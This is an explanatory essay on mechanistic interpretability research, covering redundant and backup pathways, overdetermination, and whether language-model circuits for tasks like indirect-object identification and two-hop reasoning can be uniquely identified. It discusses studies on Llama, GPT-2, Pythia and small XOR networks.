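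*A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes addition in terms of circles. In this account, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 by computing several remainders in parallel. Each remainder corresponds to a position on a circle, with one circle for division by 2, one for 5, one for 10 and so on. Together, the positions represent 14.

Some of this information is redundant. The remainder after division by 10 is enough to fix the last digit of 14. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 are also enough when combined, since 4 is the only even digit that leaves 4 when divided by 5. The model could therefore have two sufficient sources for the last digit. Goodfire's causal test steered all the circles at once, so it does not show whether the model needs each one.

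Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix with the "Clock" algorithm. Circles, helices and Haiku's size and last-digit features may be different descriptions of similar computations, but comparing components cannot show whether they are, because the descriptions come from different models.

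### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it does both. Their graph contains the two-step route and a "shortcut" that skips the intermediate step.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting groups of features. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features that promote capitals in general changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most telling experiment, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered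 "Sacramento".

The swap shows that the "Texas" step influences the answer and that the shortcut is too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" against a "California" signal. It does not show what the shortcut could do on its own, because it removes one signal and adds a competing one. Inhibiting "Dallas" would not show this either, because the shortcut starts there too.

Strong inhibition can also make each of two pathways look necessary when either would have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues clamp features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which goes further than setting them to zero. In the toy formula for overdetermination, 3a + 3b − 1, setting a to 0 while b stays at 1 leaves a margin of 2, and the answer is still right. Setting a to −1 gives a margin of −1, and the answer is wrong. The published tests show that the two-step route is real, but whether the two routes form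 a sum or overdetermine the answer is still open.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Some of the agreement between their graphs and experiments is guaranteed by the method. It holds features at their perturbed values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph's direct connections. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

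*ADAG* (2026), on automatically describing attribution graphs, reports how Llama 3.1 8B answered a similar question when one cluster of features was steered at a time. Steering a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93% probability. Steering the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the most likely answer at 53%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22% and "Atlanta" at 12%. Steering many of the other clusters hardly affected the answer, and their labels often referred to other states.

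An answer that survives an intervention is evidence of a second pathway only if the intervention fully turned off the first. Here, the intervention may have left some of the "Texas" signal in place, or other clusters may have carried part of it, so the surviving 53% may not come from a second route.

The medical examples of Lindsey and colleagues include a better candidate for overdetermination. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for two diagnoses, heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, and both promote the word "chest". Either diagnosis alone might be enough to produce that question, but the graph cannot show whether it is, because its weights measure only direct contributions.

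### Several heads that write the same answer

In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B as it wrote out its reasoning (chain of thought). The test questions are about invented creatures, so the model cannot rely on memorised facts. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must work out whether Max is bright. When it is about to write "tumpus", it may be able to copy the word from the question, from the reasoning it has already written, or from the worked examples at the start of the prompt.

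The researchers first converted each head's output into scores for tokens to find the heads that were writing the answer. They then traced each of these heads backwards, noting the positions it attended to, what those positions contained and which earlier heads had put it there, until they reached the first layer or the first token. Several heads, all in roughly the second half of the network, wrote the same answer in parallel. Some of the pathways led back to the question, others to the written reasoning or the worked examples. The mix changed from step to step, with steps that inferred a new relation drawing on the reasoning already written and most copying steps relying on the question.

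Dutta and colleagues conclude that the pathways implement different algorithms. Their different sources don't establish this, because copying "tumpus" from the question and copying it from the written reasoning could be one rule applied at two positions. The argument is stronger for pathways that lead back to the worked examples. The word plays a different role there, so a pathway that copies it from the examples would copy the wrong word whenever the examples and the question required different words. If mechanisms are distinguished by their behaviour on new inputs, that pathway would be a different mechanism.

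These pathways may also not all be active in the normal run. Dutta and colleagues wanted to avoid triggering backups, but to keep the tracing manageable, they left only some heads intact and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The reduced model still gave about 90% of the answers that the full model gets right. Backups would take over when many heads are knocked out at once, so some of the heads that write the answer in the reduced model may contribute little in the full one.

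The traces show what each head writes and where it came from, but not what would happen if one pathway were missing. They therefore cannot distinguish pathways that add up to the answer from pathways that would each produce it alone (overdetermination). Dutta and colleagues also contrast Llama-2 with GPT-2, which they describe as having a unique algorithm for the "Mary" task. That contrast is harder to maintain now that Chen and colleagues have found two nearly disjoint circuits for that task.

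*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, finds the same broad pattern in other studies. Models often try to answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two computations converge in later layers. The survey also reports that, without any ablation, a model can make an internal mistake in an early step and still reach the right answer. A second pathway sufficient for the answer could explain this, but so could a single pathway in which later layers correct the mistake.

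### Pathways that appear after an ablation

In the "Mary" circuit, Wang and colleagues identified a group of heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated the main name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying and restored much of the model's performance. Chen and colleagues describe these backups as largely inactive in the normal run. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation after ablating whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. Dutta and colleagues, citing that work, consider the tendency much stronger in large models.

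This can happen without any part of the network detecting the damage, because every later component reads the shared sum, and an ablation changes that sum. For example, a late head might write a name only when the name is not yet strongly present in the sum. In the normal run, the name movers have already written the name, so this head writes almost nothing. If the name movers are ablated, the name is no longer strongly present, so the head writes it.

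When a backup can compensate for a missing component, the effect of an ablation is a poor guide to what that component did. In a partial version of the toy backup, b's pathway can replace half of what a supplies. In the normal run, a contributes 3 to the margin. Ablating a removes those 3 but switches on 1.5 from b, so the margin drops by only 1.5 and a looks half as important as it was. One can avoid this mistake by comparing a component's direct contribution in the normal run with the drop after its removal, since the difference is the compensation.

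Backups can also mislead search methods more seriously. In the original toy backup, a search that happens to discard a before testing b will keep b. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful, yet it consists entirely of a pathway that carried no signal when the model made the prediction. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this kind of rerouting as one reason many edges are individually dispensable, so a greedy search has to choose among them.

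A pathway whose effect appears only after an ablation may, however, support a competing answer rather than back up the original one. In another medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, a pregnant patient has high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and the model suggests asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia. When the researchers inhibited the "preeclampsia" features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders. Features for those disorders, a competing diagnosis, had been active all along. If both diagnoses had called for the same question, the output would have stayed the same, and the competing pathway would have looked like a backup to anyone who saw only the output.

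### Whether a backup is part of the mechanism

If a backup head writes nothing when GPT-2 predicts "Mary" in the normal run, there is a good case that it has no part in that prediction. Deleting it would change nothing, and it is not a cause of the output under Halpern's stricter definition.

The completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues leads to the opposite conclusion, that a complete circuit must include the backups. When the main name movers are removed, the full model still works, but a circuit without the backups fails.

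These verdicts apply to different questions. Completeness covers everything the model could use for the task, including what it would use after damage. Someone who wants to know how robust a behaviour is, or how to remove it, needs an explanation that includes the backups. But someone who asks what produced "Mary" on this occasion is asking about the computation that took place, and a head that wrote nothing was not part of it. For a single prediction, it is better to reserve "mechanism" for that computation and report the backup separately as a fact about the model.

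A researcher can tell a backup from overdetermination by ablating the main pathway while keeping the other frozen at its normal signal, as in the toy example. If the answer stays the same, the second pathway, or something else that was already active, was already sufficient to produce it.

Real heads will often fall between these extremes. A "largely inactive" head can still make a small contribution, such as 0.1 of a 3.56 margin. The same head could also contribute more on another prompt, so it would be a backup only for some inputs.

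Chen and colleagues argue that backups cannot explain the two circuits they found, which they regard as part of the model's normal operation. But they tested each circuit by setting every other edge to zero, and an ablation that heavy could itself activate dormant components. The test shows that either circuit can do the task, but not whether both do it in the intact model.

### The *Lion King* neurons

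Researchers now commonly use groups of neurons to explain model behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks similar to transcoders). They trace circuits directly through the neurons.

Yavuz's two-hop study responds to an example from Goodfire. As Yavuz recounts it, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons picked from an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed, that probability was 0.91. The example shows that the group matters, but according to Yavuz, the public write-up does not explain why the group has 18 neurons or what removing smaller subsets would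 do.

Patching a whole group of 12 neurons changed the answer in 28 cases using Yavuz's own groups, and a single neuron was enough in 8 of them. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 3 of 10 of these cases in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz judged these subsets only by the margin, without generating text to confirm the results. The four small subsets that were checked this way, on the *Lion King* question in Qwen, all contain the same two neurons.

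Besides removing information, patching pushes the model towards the intermediate answer ("Simba") and away from the correct one ("Scar"). It raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Part of the drop in margin is not specific to the intermediate answer. When Yavuz patched in signals from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model.

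Yavuz chose the six neurons with the strongest measured effects when patched alone and the six with the strongest estimated effects among the rest. This procedure tends to leave out backups, because a backup neuron does little when patched alone. The rarity of strong interactions among these 12 neurons is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has backups elsewhere.

### How a plain sum produces separate sufficient sets

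Suppose the margin is 3.9, patching any one of 12 neurons lowers it by exactly 1, and these effects add up. Patching any four of the neurons then changes the answer, but patching only three does not. There are 495 sets of four, and the 12 neurons can be split into three such sets that share no neurons. These three sets are not separate mechanisms, because all 12 neurons make small contributions to the same total.

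If the margin is 6.1 instead, the smallest sufficient set has seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap because there are only 12 neurons. If the margin is above 12, even all 12 together are not enough. Only the margin differs between these cases.

Yavuz's results follow this order. Separate sets were common when the margin was below 4 and much less common above it. In 9 of the 13 cases with larger margins, all the sufficient sets overlapped. In 4 further cases, all with margins of at least 4.6, the whole group failed to change the answer. Yavuz points out the role of the margin, but the arithmetic above and the conclusion that separate sets need not mean separate mechanisms are inferred here from the published numbers.

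These numbers can also test whether the neurons' effects are all positive and simply add up. If so, two separate sets can each overcome the margin only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. Yavuz gives results for seven questions on which all three models could be compared. In Gemma, the whole group's median effect was 1.80 times the margin, so the effect can have exceeded twice the margin on at most three questions. But five questions had separate sufficient sets, so at least two are exceptions. In Llama, the median was 1.83 and four questions had such sets, so at least one is an exception. Qwen's results, with a median of 1.52 and one such question, are consistent with the rule.

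A strict sum therefore does not explain everything. Diminishing returns would account for the exceptions, and would also fit the earlier finding that subsets had about a fifth less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects. Suppose again that each neuron alone lowers the margin by 1, but that each pair of neurons in a set reduces the set's total effect by 0.06. Five neurons then lower the margin by 4.4, and all 12 lower it by about 8.0. If the margin is 4.3, two non-overlapping sets of five can each change the answer, although the whole group's effect is only 1.9 times the margin.

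Yavuz could not have detected a shortfall of 0.06 logits in any single pair, because repeated measurements of the same subset differed by as much as 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. But over the 66 pairs in a group, such shortfalls add up to about 4 logits. Alternatively, patching some of the 12 neurons may raise the margin, which would also make the whole group weaker than its best subsets suggest.

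Diminishing returns from patching more neurons do not suggest a second mechanism. Removing two pathways together does more harm than the sum of their separate effects if one backs up the other, and less if the answer requires both. Patching Yavuz's neurons together does less harm than the sum, as in the second case. Once patching has disrupted part of the computation, patching more of it does less further harm. Finding two mechanisms for "Scar" would require the reverse experiment, which starts from a run in which the model answers "Simba" and restores one set of neurons at a time to see whether each set brings back "Scar" without the other.

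## Different subnetworks that each reproduce the same behaviour

When researchers test whole circuits for sufficiency, many different circuits often pass. This is a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence is compatible with only one value of it. For example, x is not identifiable if all we know is that x + y = 10. Likewise, a test identifies a circuit only if no other circuit in the network would pass it.

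### Every explanation of a very small network

A search of GPT-2 that finds two circuits may have missed thousands of others, but researchers can check every candidate in a small enough network. In a 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues investigated whether a simple network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They used tiny multilayer networks and Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Chen and colleagues name this study as the closest precedent for their own work.

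The number of candidate subnetworks grows quickly even in networks this small. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 10 connections, so there are 1,024 ways to choose which to keep. With three neurons per hidden layer there are 18 connections and 262,144 choices, and with four there are 28 connections and about 268 million choices.

One can explain such a network by finding a circuit and then interpreting it as a series of logic gates, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Uniqueness can fail at both steps of either approach, and in these small networks it failed at all four:

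- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
- A single circuit fitted several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network's internal signals.
- A single algorithm matched several places in the network.

One circuit can have two interpretations because neurons produce graded signals, and an interpretation has to treat each signal as true or false. Suppose an XOR circuit has two neurons with the following values, and its output is true when the first neuron's value exceeds the second's by more than 0.1.

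| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | False |
| One true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | True |
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | False |

If signals above 0.5 count as true, the first neuron computes OR, the second computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". But if the cut-off is 0.7 for the first neuron and 0.3 for the second, the first computes AND and the second computes OR. "OR but not AND" still gives the right output for every input, so testing on ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two interpretations.

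An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. If we set the first neuron to 0.9 and the second to 0.1, a combination that no input produces, the difference is 0.8 and the output is true. The first interpretation reads these values as OR being true and AND being false, so it correctly predicts true. The second reads them as OR being false and AND being true, so it wrongly predicts false. In the study's networks, however, incompatible explanations remained even under tests that intervened on internal signals.

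Alternative subnetworks matter little to someone who only wants to predict the network's output, but they matter more to someone who wants to show that the network doesn't rely on a particular input.

### What makes equivalent circuits more common

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the design and training of small networks on Boolean tasks to see when several equivalent circuits appear. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with circuit uniqueness. One was L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero by penalising their total size.

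Task complexity strongly predicted the networks' pathways and circuits. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had increasingly redundant circuits. The number of circuits can therefore rise even when only one pathway remains.

Many subnetworks can reproduce the same behaviour just because they include different idle connections. Suppose 6 of a network's 10 connections produce the behaviour and the other 4 have no effect on the answer. Any selection that includes those 6 will reproduce the behaviour, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such selections. Each further idle connection doubles the number. Wider layers add connections, and simpler tasks probably leave more of them idle, so the number of sufficient circuits can reflect a network's spare capacity more than its mechanisms. Searching for the smallest circuit removes these duplicates but leaves any alternatives that rely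 on different connections.

### Whether stricter tests leave one circuit

A series of forum posts put one small XOR network through increasingly hard tests. In *How Far Can Observation Take Us*, the network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several different sets of neurons, each running alone, gave the right output for all four inputs, and each set worked with several different choices of edges. Preferring the smallest circuit did not identify a single one, because some of the alternatives had the same number of edges.

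The next test added noise to the inputs and compared how well the circuits tracked the full network. For the two best sets, numbered 34 and 44 in the posts, the result depended on the measure. Set 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely when both inputs were near 0, but set 34 agreed with the network's final answers more often. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), did not distinguish the two sets either.

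When the network was instead trained almost without noise, the circuits differed more on the tests, but different tests favoured different circuits. Set 44 handled noise better than a third set, 47, but set 47 did better on distant inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network on noisy inputs, which is a flaw in an explanation because it should reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the series, treats the circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. It then swaps signals between a clean run and a corrupted run in four tests:

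- Sufficiency: the circuit's clean signals should restore the answer in the corrupted run.
- Necessity: the circuit's corrupted signals should destroy the answer in the clean run.
- Completeness: the environment's clean signals should not restore the answer in the corrupted run.
- Independence: the environment's corrupted signals should not destroy the answer in the clean run.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only set 34 had the top score for completeness and for independence. The tests for sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they probably differ in whether the experiment freezes the circuit's signals or the environment's. When it freezes the environment's signals, the circuit has to recompute its own, so interference from outside can reach it.

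These tests identified one set of neurons but could not distinguish between different sets of edges connecting those neurons, which all scored the same. This result comes from a single network with four possible inputs, so it is weak evidence of how often stricter tests will succeed elsewhere. But it shows that such tests can fail even when every alternative is available for comparison.

### Circuits in GPT-2 that overlap as little as possible

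Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They searched for "sheaves", which are circuits that contribute to the behaviour and can also sustain it when every other edge is set to zero. This is stricter than the usual condition, in which the other edges carry signals from a corrupted prompt, because those signals retain much of the information that the corrupted prompt shares with the original.

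Their method builds on DiscoGP and its trained edge masks. Once DiscoGP has found one circuit, R, they run it again with an additional penalty for reusing R's edges. The full training objective is

L = L(fidelity) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λ_c L(completeness) + λₒ L(overlap)

and the new term is

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole network, lₑ is the adjustable mask parameter for edge e, and σ converts lₑ to a value between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the mask favours keeping the edge. The sparsity term is the same sum taken over all edges. If λₛ and λₒ are equal, keeping an edge from the first circuit adds twice the penalty of keeping a new one. The search can still reuse an edge if it is useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

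The completeness term makes the search select circuits whose removal causes the network to fail, so this failure is weaker evidence than it would be for a circuit found another way.

Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the "Mary" task overlap by 4.1%, about twice the 1.9% (about 46 shared edges) expected from two random selections of the same sizes. They describe this overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs that differed only in their random starting values overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher who compared only a few such runs might mistake this moderate agreement for stability.

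They found similar pairs for other tasks. Most of these tasks involve a grammatical choice, such as "herself" rather than "himself" after "Margaret is describing". Overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and accuracy from 91.3% to 100%.

The circuits look less distinct when compared by components rather than edges. The two circuits for the "Mary" task have a component overlap of 64.2%. That is not much above chance, because each circuit includes more than two-thirds of all the components, and random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. Still, the two circuits use largely the same components, connected differently, rather than separate regions of the network.

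### Eleven edges that every circuit kept

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the "Mary" task, averaging 928 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they include 7,382 different edges, or 23% of the network, but only 11 edges are in all 20 circuits. From this and similar results on other tasks, they conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core.

The numbers support the opposite conclusion at least as well. If each circuit were a random 2.9% of the network, the chance that even one edge would appear in all 20 would be effectively zero. The searches were also penalised for reusing edges, yet they kept these 11. The number of shared edges fell to 11 with the sixteenth circuit and stayed there for the remaining four. According to an appendix to the paper, the edges shared across runs can be seen as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

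The 11 shared edges are also enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time when everything else is set to zero. They make up about 1% of an average circuit, and edge overlap counts each of them the same as an edge that contributes nothing. Two circuits could therefore have a very low overlap and still depend on the same few edges. The pair with 4.1% overlap could be tested directly by running their 96 shared edges alone. If those edges performed well, the pair would look much more like two versions of one circuit.

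Chen and colleagues searched the 11 edges for the smallest subset that still works and found three that together score 86.7% without the other eight. These three edges form a single pathway, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one attention head late in the network, and from that head to the output.

The three edges in this tiny circuit suggest roughly how it could succeed, though this explanation is not a finding of the paper. The head receives values but no queries or keys, so its attention cannot depend on the words, and it gives equal weight to every position it can read. In the sentence about Mary and John, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" has more weight in the average. If the head lowers the logits of the names it reads, it lowers "John" more than "Mary", and the circuit ranks "Mary" higher. The accuracy measure would permit this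 shortcut because it compares "Mary" only with "John", not with every other word.

In the intact model, the head also receives queries and keys, so it can attend to some words more than others. Even if the three edges are important in that model, the head may be doing something different from what it does with only those edges.

### Splitting the task in two

The three edges are hard to replace. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. When they excluded the edges from the start, the search found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. These circuits therefore seem to share a core set of edges on the task as a whole.

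They reply that the "Mary" task mixes two sentence templates, one with the names in the order Mary, John, John and the other with the order John, Mary, John. They searched for circuits on each template separately, with all three edges prohibited, and report that they still found sparse and highly functional ones. These circuits use less than 3.5% of the network's edges. Without them, the network scores 49.2% on the first template and 48.0% on the second. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when the two templates are treated as one task.

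However, each template is easier than the mixture, because a circuit can succeed on one template just by promoting the first name and on the other just by promoting the second. Neither rule works on the mixture. The new circuits may therefore be alternatives to the core or shortcuts for narrower tasks. Running each circuit on the other template would help distinguish these possibilities.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model, with a strange result.

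| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

In this experiment, the first cut has almost no effect, but the second causes a drop of about 68 percentage points. A simple chain would not behave this way, because one cut already stops it and a second should make no further difference. A backup could explain why the first cut is harmless, but it would then have to fail when any second edge of the already broken chain is removed. The paper does not explain the pattern.

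These numbers come from the full model, which has thousands of other edges, though the paper presents them as evidence that no single edge in the three-edge circuit is indispensable. In the three-edge circuit alone, removing any edge disconnects the input from the output, so the circuit's answer can no longer depend on the sentence.

The two-edge result also counts against the paper's broader claim that the behaviour is not localised. If deleting 2 particular edges out of more than 32,000 makes the model prefer the wrong name most of the time, that pair matters a great deal. No simple account of the pathway predicts this pattern, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it as evidence for or against the claim.

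### Why many selections of edges can give the same output

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. They treat each edge as adding a fixed contribution to the output, so a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that many of these sums must be nearly equal.

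The argument uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. A network with 30 edges has 30,045,015 possible circuits of exactly 10 edges. If their margins fall into 1,000 narrow bins, at least one bin must contain 30,046 or more circuits, all with nearly the same margin.

In the general version, circuits have s edges out of E, no contribution is larger than B, outputs within δ of each other count as matching, and D output values have to match. Two different circuits must produce nearly the same output if

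C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where C(E, s) is the number of possible circuits and the right-hand side limits the number of bins. If one bin contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any given one, it must also contain a pair with low overlap. Finally, if the full model's top logit leads every other by at least γ, and no logit in the circuit's output differs from the full model's by as much as γ/2, the circuit gives the same answer.

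The proof leaves out the network's normalisation layers, which would prevent contributions from simply adding up. It also assumes that the output responds linearly when edges are removed. That is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but running a circuit alone in GPT-2 means removing about 97% of the network's edges.

A more serious gap is that the pigeonhole argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could differ from the full model in the same way. Concluding that both are faithful also requires their outputs to be close to the full model's, which the paper assumes rather than proves.

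It is also unclear whether the counting condition holds for GPT-2. In the proof's simplified graph, each head and each MLP block contributes one removable edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each additional output value that has to match at least doubles the right-hand side of the inequality above, so the count no longer guarantees a coincidence once 156 values have to match. A test on several hundred prompts involves at least several hundred values. Near-coincidences may still be common, because the graph in the experiments has many more edges and contributions are probably correlated across prompts. The theorem makes this plausible but does not prove it.

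If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for several mechanisms. Circuits whose many small contributions happen to add up to the same total need not follow different algorithms, or any recognisable algorithm. They would resemble the different sets of neurons in Yavuz's study that could each use up the same small margin.

### Asking the circuit to match more of the output

The theorem also implies that circuits should become more alike as more of the output has to match. In a relevant comparison, Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another method that trains masks, with two objectives. One trained the circuit only to get the task's answer right, and the other trained it to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, with the match measured by KL divergence.

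| Task and objective | Lowest overlap between runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" task, answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| "Mary" task, all probabilities | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python comments, answer only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python comments, all probabilities | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

In the second task, the model must complete a comment in Python code with the right variable name. On both tasks, even the least similar pair of circuits overlapped much more when all the probabilities had to match. These circuits were also larger, which raises overlap slightly. However, random circuits of the sizes found for the "Mary" task would overlap by less than 1% under either objective.

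Chen and colleagues think the higher overlap gives a misleading appearance of stability, because matching every probability forces the search to keep edges that preserve the model's general output but have little to do with the task. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the lower accuracies. Many of the shared edges may well be there because they help predict which words are generally likely after "gave a drink to".

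Another explanation for the same numbers is that much of the diversity comes from using too weak a test. Many selections of edges can choose between two names, but fewer can also reproduce the model's confidence and its ranking of other words. Both explanations could be partly right. Matching the logit margin on every prompt would be a useful intermediate test, because it constrains the task-specific computation without requiring the circuit to predict unrelated words.

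An overlap of 0.340 is still far from 1, so the stricter objective reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The ambiguity also appears with other models and search methods. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, 20 circuits for the "Mary" task shared only 39 of 11,470 edges, though their average accuracy was just 79.6%. Chen and colleagues also got different circuits from ACDC and EAP after changes that should not matter to the task.

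### Working alone and working in the intact model

The low-overlap pair suggests that a circuit that is sufficient alone can stop being sufficient when other edges are added. The network fails when the first circuit is removed, even though most of the second is still there. This is not conclusive, because removing the first circuit also removes the edges that the two circuits share, and the second may need them.

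The circuits for the two templates include none of the three core edges, so the full model without those edges still contains both circuits. That model scores 31.2% on an equal mixture of the templates, so it can score at most 62.4% on either one, and only if it gets every sentence of the other wrong. If the two circuits each score above 80% alone, as "highly functional" would suggest, then adding the rest of the network, apart from the three core edges, makes both less accurate.

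This can happen if the other edges push towards the wrong name. The toy example's formula for a sum, 2a + 2b − 3, shows how. Let a and b stand for two circuits, and −3 now for the contribution of the rest of the network. In the intact model the margin is 1, and the answer is right. Setting everything except one circuit to zero also removes the −3, so the margin is 2 and the answer is still right. But if only one circuit is removed from the intact model, the margin is −1 and the answer is wrong.

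In this simple sum, as in the main result for the low-overlap pair, each circuit works alone, but the network fails if either is removed. The answer is not overdetermined in this example, because the intact model needs both circuits. Each circuit is sufficient alone only because the test also removes the opposing contributions it would otherwise have to overcome.

Whether these circuits also operate in the intact model depends partly on whether their edges carry the same signals there. A component in an isolated circuit receives only a small part of its normal input, so it may compute something different, as the head in the three-edge circuit probably does.

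Accuracy alone cannot show whether an isolated circuit preserves part of the original computation. One could check by comparing the signals on the circuit's edges when it runs alone with the signals on the same edges in the intact model. A close match would be good evidence that it does.

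## Telling different circuits from different mechanisms

When a search returns different circuits for different kinds of input, the model may not have a separate mechanism for each. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, varied only how common the words in the prompt were, and checked whether the resulting circuits behaved differently. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but further tests gave little evidence that they were. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

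### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target, so it has to find where the five words appeared before and copy what followed them. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones, which removes the cue for copying.

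The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text of the Pythia models. Words in the rarest band occur roughly 1.3 to 4.5 times per million tokens, and those in the most common band occur 54 to 186 times. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths, and a fifth, control condition drew on all four bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using freshly generated prompts each time. This produced 75 circuits. They used one pruning threshold per model across all conditions, so the threshold cannot explain differences between bands.

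The four larger models copy the target at least 92.9% of the time in every word-frequency band. Pythia-70M does so only 30% of the time on the rarest words and 67% on the most common, which makes its circuits harder to interpret. Removing a circuit from the network reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to 0.44% in the others.

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the gap was only 0.013 to 0.032. In Pythia-1.4B, the average edge overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two searches on the same kind of words therefore find circuits that differ almost as much as a rare-word circuit differs from a common-word one. Low overlap between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit is not, by itself, strong evidence of specialisation.

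Other structural differences suggested specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words tended to have more edges. Edges shared by all five conditions made up 65.5% of an average circuit in Pythia-70M, but only 15.4% in Pythia-1.4B.

### Running each circuit on the other inputs

A transfer test takes a circuit found under one condition and runs it on inputs from another. For example, if rare words had their own mechanism, a circuit found on common words should fail on rare ones.

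Whole circuits mostly pass this test, though not equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands score 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands score only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Part of the reason is that rare words are harder. Even circuits from the two rarer bands score just 79.9% and 85.9% on their own words. The rare-word circuits are also larger, with about 2,500 edges against 2,100, so they are more likely to contain the edges needed for common words. Poor transfer in one direction can therefore mean that pruning removed too much from the smaller circuit.

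To focus on the edges that differ, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appears in. Edges found in all five form the universal core, and edges found in only one are band-specific. The researchers ran the core alone, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. If Δ(b→b′) is the gain on condition b′ from adding the edges specific to condition b, then

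transfer efficiency of b = [average of Δ(b→b′) over the other conditions b′] / Δ(b→b)

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the edges help the other conditions as much as their own, and 0 means they don't help the others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges raised accuracy by an average of 0.756 (75.6 percentage points) on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, so transfer efficiency was 0.733 / 0.756 = 0.97. The lowest average efficiency was 0.81, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

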